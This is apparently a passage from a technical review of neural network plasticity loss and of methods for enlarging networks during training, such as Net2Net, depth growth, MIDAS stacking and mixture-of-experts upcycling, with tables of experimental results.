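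Using a larger network does not reliably prevent a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that a model with 5 million parameters lost plasticity sooner than one with 27 million, but all three models it compared lost plasticity with enough training. This happened even though the kind of training data stayed the same, so sudden changes of task cannot be the only cause. However, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually.

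In reinforcement learning, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that small, fully connected networks kept their plasticity, while large ones developed more inactive units and much smaller gradients. Large networks with only some of the possible connections mostly avoided this. Adding fully connected units to a stalled network because it seems to lack capacity could therefore make the stall worse.

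Most remedies leave the network the same size. *AltNet* describes Continual Backprop and ReDo, which reset units that are inactive or contribute little. Other methods reset whole networks, add normalisation before the activation function, or change the activation function.

### A diagnostic order

When a network stalls, researchers can try four changes, from the least drastic to the most:

| Change | If the network now learns the task | If it still fails |
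|---|---|---|
| Train longer | Training was unfinished | The plateau may be longer still, or there may be another cause |
| Change the seed or the starting weights | The search had failed or was too slow, and capacity was sufficient | Solutions may be rare, or there may be none |
| Reset unused units | The network had probably lost plasticity | It may have lost plasticity in another way, or may lack capacity |
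| Train a larger network from scratch | Size helps, but the smaller network may still have had the capacity | Size alone is probably not the problem |

Grokking can come long after a network has fitted its training examples, so it is hard to know how much longer to train. Training again with larger starting weights is a useful way to test whether compounding is causing the plateau. If the plateau is no shorter, it probably has another cause.

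A reset also gives units new random weights, so it may help only because they start again from different values. To check this, researchers can train new networks of the same size on the current data. If the new networks learn the task reliably and the old one does not, the old one has lost plasticity. If the new networks also fail, loss of plasticity is not the main problem.

The larger network should be trained from scratch, because enlarging the stalled one would carry over its old weights and any loss of plasticity. Even if the larger network succeeds, the small one may have had enough capacity, because larger networks often learn faster and more reliably. A further test is to train the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. Success would show that it had the capacity all along, but failure could mean that training again missed weights that work. Establishing for certain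 that the network is too small requires a proof like the one for exclusive-or.

If the larger network fails too, its shape may be wrong for the task. For example, making a network wider helps little when it must work out the result of a long list of rearrangements. It needs more layers or a way to write out its steps.

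## What happens when a network is enlarged during training

Training a larger network from scratch discards what the smaller one has learned. Researchers can instead enlarge the smaller network partway through training and continue. Many methods set the new weights so that the enlarged network at first gives the same outputs as before. With these methods, adding units causes no immediate jump in performance, and any improvement has to come from further training.

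### Copying a hidden unit

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, called such changes function-preserving. To widen a layer, they copied some of its hidden units. For example, a ReLU unit might have incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 0.6. Copying it adds a second unit with the same incoming weights and gives both units an outgoing weight of 0.3. If both inputs are 1, each unit has an activation of 1, so together they contribute 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to the output, as the original unit did. The same holds for any other input, because the two units always have equal activations.

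Copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weight equally between the copies doesn't by itself let the network learn anything new, because identical copies receive identical corrections and keep acting as one unit. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens add a little noise to the copied weights, unless the training method already treats the copies differently at random. Splitting the outgoing weight unequally also works, because the correction to a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight. If the copies' outgoing weights are 0.5 and 0.1, the first copy's incoming weights receive corrections five times as large as the second's, so the copies become different.

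However, an unequal split fails if the small network has completely stopped improving. The enlarged network then starts at a stationary point, usually a saddle point, and needs noise to leave it. Growth by copying can therefore begin with a plateau, which can last longer when there is less noise.

According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), there are only two ways to add units without changing the output that work for any activation function. One is to copy a unit and split its outgoing weights between the copies, and the other is to add units whose contributions cancel. The simplest case of the second is a new unit with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Training can start to change its outgoing weights at once if its activation is correlated with the remaining error, much as it does for a newly recruited unit in cascade-correlation.

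*Net2Net* also adds whole layers. A new ReLU layer can start by passing on each activation unchanged, since a ReLU leaves positive numbers and zero as they are. This does not work with logistic units, which change the numbers they receive.

In an experiment on image recognition, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens started from a trained network with about 30% of the usual number of weights in most layers. After they widened it, it reached the same final accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch, but sooner, which saves time for someone who already has the small network. They concluded that a network's final size determines its accuracy.

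### Doubling the width of a language model

In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) doubled the width of language models halfway through training runs of 200 billion tokens. Their main model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They doubled the number of hidden units in each expert, the length of the vectors that pass between layers, or both.

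Plain copying kept the outputs the same, but the models then improved more slowly and ended with a higher loss than models whose new weights were random. This was partly because the training method keeps running averages of past gradients, and copying these averages to the new units, or clearing all of them, left the copies identical. Yu and colleagues cleared them only for the new units and temporarily raised those units' learning rate by up to 30%. With these changes, copying gave the lowest final loss of the methods they compared.

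| Part doubled | Final loss, full size from the start | Final loss, grown | Average test score, full size | Average test score, grown | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.3096 | 2.3153 | 59.64 | 60.30 | 20% |
| Vectors between layers | 2.2795 | 2.2933 | 60.46 | 61.13 | 25% |
| Both | 2.2225 | 2.2415 | 60.89 | 62.55 | 35% |

The grown models were trained on the same number of tokens as the full-size ones but used less computation, so their slightly higher loss is unsurprising. When Yu and colleagues gave both methods equal computation, the grown models had lower loss.

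Arithmetic, one of the 12 tests, improved by 5 to 11 points and accounts for more than half of their total gain in test scores in every row, and for over 90% in the middle row. Growth alone does not explain this improvement, since models grown by plain copying did worse at arithmetic than full-size models in two of the three comparisons.

Enlarging a network may not require preserving its outputs. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added noise to everything. The enlarged models recovered the small model's loss within a few steps and then learned faster than models grown with *Net2Net*, in comparisons up to 610 million parameters. The loss can therefore jump when the model is enlarged and then drop steeply, but the first part of that drop only regains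 what the model had already learned.

Mallik and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice. When a model was enlarged beyond a certain factor, it learned no faster than one trained from scratch. The advantage of enlarging a model was largest when the enlarged model trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, and it shrank with longer training. They did not count the compute used to train the small model, so their comparison is useful mainly to people who already have a small model.

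### From no layers to sixty

Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, enlarged networks far more drastically. Some started with no transformer layers, only a vector for each token and an output layer. Without attention, such a network cannot use words before the current one to predict the next. Bu trained one of these for 480,000 of 600,000 steps, then inserted 60 layers with random weights, which brought it to 7 billion parameters.

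When the network was enlarged, the loss spiked, then fell to within 0.2% of the loss of a network that had been full-size from the start. The whole run took about 80% less computation than training that network. Bu had estimated from other runs that catching up would take about 40,000 steps, a twelfth of the time before growth.

The small network could not have made this jump, because no setting of its weights would let it use earlier words. But the full-size network learned the same thing earlier in the run without growing, so keeping the network small for 480,000 steps delayed the improvement.

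To check that the first stage had been useful, Bu trained a full-size network from scratch for 120,000 steps, the same number that the enlarged network had trained for after growth. This used nearly as much computation as the whole grown run, because the small network took so little to train, but it ended with a clearly higher loss. The token vectors and output layer from the first stage must therefore have helped, even though they made up only about 2% of the final network.

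Starting the new layers at zero would have avoided the spike in loss, but Bu found that this can block learning. Yu and colleagues also found that the size of the spike did not predict the final loss. A smooth loss curve when the network grows therefore does not reliably show whether the new units will be useful.

Growth worked best while the learning rate was still constant. When Bu added the layers after the learning rate had fallen, the networks did not catch up.

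### Stacked models and reasoning

Another way to add layers is to copy existing ones in several stages. In 2024, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues introduced MIDAS, which repeatedly copies a block of layers in the middle of the network. They found that it sped up training and improved reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as better reasoning at the same level of text prediction, and says the reason is still an open question.

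Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, repeated the experiment with networks that started with four layers and grew by four at a time. They also tried a variant, LIDAS, which always copies the exact middle four layers. Growing took about 77% as much computation as training at full size. They tested the finished models on mathematical word problems and on "reasoning primitives", which are artificial tasks such as looking up the value of a variable:

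| Parameters | Training | Loss | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | Full size | 2.18 | 3.7% | 30.1% |
| 360 million | MIDAS | 2.18 | 4.4% | 28.2% |
| 360 million | LIDAS | 2.16 | 4.4% | 31.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Full size | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| 1.7 billion | MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| 1.7 billion | LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The replication is convincing for the larger models but only partial for the smaller ones, where MIDAS did worse than full-size training on the primitives. MIDAS's lead on word problems at 1.7 billion parameters shrank to about one point after all the models trained further on mathematical web pages, but its lead on the primitives stayed above ten points.

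A full-size model with a different normalisation scored 44.4% on the primitives, more than MIDAS, so growth is not the only way to improve performance on them. It was worse at word problems, though, scoring 11.0%.

The grown models work differently inside. Kapl and colleagues estimated what each 1.7-billion-parameter model would answer if it stopped after a given layer. On one of the primitives, the full-size model was about as accurate after layer 18 as after layer 24, its last, while the grown models kept improving to the last layer. When the researchers swapped neighbouring blocks of eight layers in the middle, the full-size model fell to chance on this task, but the grown models stayed above it. This is likely because the grown blocks began as copies and still do similar work. These results don't show that the difference causes better reasoning.

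In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models with 3 billion parameters. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the LIDAS model scored about 7 points higher than the full-size model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It was worse at predicting the first tokens of a text but better after about the thousandth, so it made more use of context. Each model was trained only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

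They also traced the model's induction heads, which find and continue repeated text. Of the 12 strongest in the finished model, ten descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The skill came from the small network, and growth made copies of it. Early growth steps briefly weakened this behaviour, but the heads recovered with further training.

An experiment with smaller networks suggests that growing a network can also change the order in which it learns, probably because the network starts out shallow and not because it later gains layers. The task was to label an image using labelled examples from the same sequence. When the labels changed from one sequence to the next, networks that grew from four layers to 12 learned to use the examples earlier than networks that had 12 layers from the start. Networks that kept only four layers also learned to do this earlier than the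 networks that started with 12.

With fixed labels, a network can either use the examples or memorise which label belongs to which kind of image. Here the grown networks memorised less than the 12-layer networks and kept more of their ability to use the examples.

Looped models, which apply the same layers several times and never gain any, showed a similar preference for context. At the 3-billion scale, the looped model also beat the full-size one on GSM8K with only about 2.45 billion parameters. Repeating the same computation may therefore matter more than adding layers. A fully grown model also has the same architecture, and so the same capacity, as the full-size model it outperforms. Its better reasoning comes from the weights found in training, not from being able to represent more functions.

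### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

In a dense model, every weight is used to process every token. To convert a dense model into a mixture of experts, researchers usually copy the hidden units that follow attention in each layer to make identical experts, then add a router that chooses experts for each token. If the router's shares for the chosen experts add up to 100%, the conversion does not change the model's output, because averaging identical outputs gives the same output. Even a random router sends different tokens to different experts, so the experts receive different weight updates and become different without added noise.

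In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) measured how long the head start lasts, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. Conversion is more efficient when the budget for further training is small, but above a certain number of tokens, training the mixture from scratch is more efficient. The advantage also shrinks if the dense model was larger or had already trained for longer. Bu notes that several earlier studies found converted models falling behind after a few hundred billion tokens.

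*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) enlarges a mixture of experts from 3 to 6 billion parameters by duplicating either its layers or its experts. In trained language models, the weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the middle ones, and the paper argues that growth should preserve this pattern. Placing each copied layer next to its original preserves it, but stacking a copy of the whole network on top of the original does not. In Bu's tests on other networks, the two arrangements gave almost the same results.

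### A separate column for each task

Enlarging a network can also protect its old skills. In 2016, Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind proposed progressive neural networks, which gain a new column of layers for each new task. The program freezes the existing columns before training the new one. The new column receives activations from the old columns but sends nothing back, so learning the new task cannot change any answer on the old ones. The new column starts from random weights, and its performance on the new task can plateau and jump like that of any other network.

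This protection is complete, but it requires many extra connections. If every column has the same width and receives connections from all the earlier ones, ten tasks require 55 sets of connections between one layer and the next, compared with ten for separate networks. The program also needs the task's identity to read the answer from the right column. A single full-size network could learn all the tasks together and keep every skill, but its developers would need the old training examples as well as the new ones.

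### Neuron Pursuit

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, base their method on saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The method starts with one hidden unit in each layer and trains the network until the loss stops falling. It then adds a unit, choosing the unit's layer and weights, and trains the enlarged network. It repeats these steps as needed. Unlike cascade-correlation, it keeps training the old units.

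The new unit's weights follow the direction in which a fixed network would leave the saddle point. As in Kunin and colleagues' theory, the unit's contribution in that direction agrees closely with the remaining error. Kumar and Haupt proved that, for certain saddle points and smooth activation functions, dormant units in deeper networks also turn towards such directions.

In a test of the theory on a three-layer network with units that square their net input, the loss had hardly changed after 180,000 steps near a saddle point, but one dormant unit in the first layer had grown much larger than the others. Neuron Pursuit should avoid much of this wait because it selects the direction of a new unit's weights when it adds the unit. The loss can then start to fall soon after the network grows, since gradient descent no longer has to find that direction on the plateau.

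The theory also explains why adding a unit to a working network can be much easier than training a network from tiny weights. Every layer is weak at the start of training, but later the active units carry signals through the other layers, and only the dormant unit's own weights are small. In the three-layer squaring network, making all the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the first alignment phase about 100,000-fold, while making only the dormant weights ten times smaller at a later saddle point lengthens the alignment phase there about tenfold.
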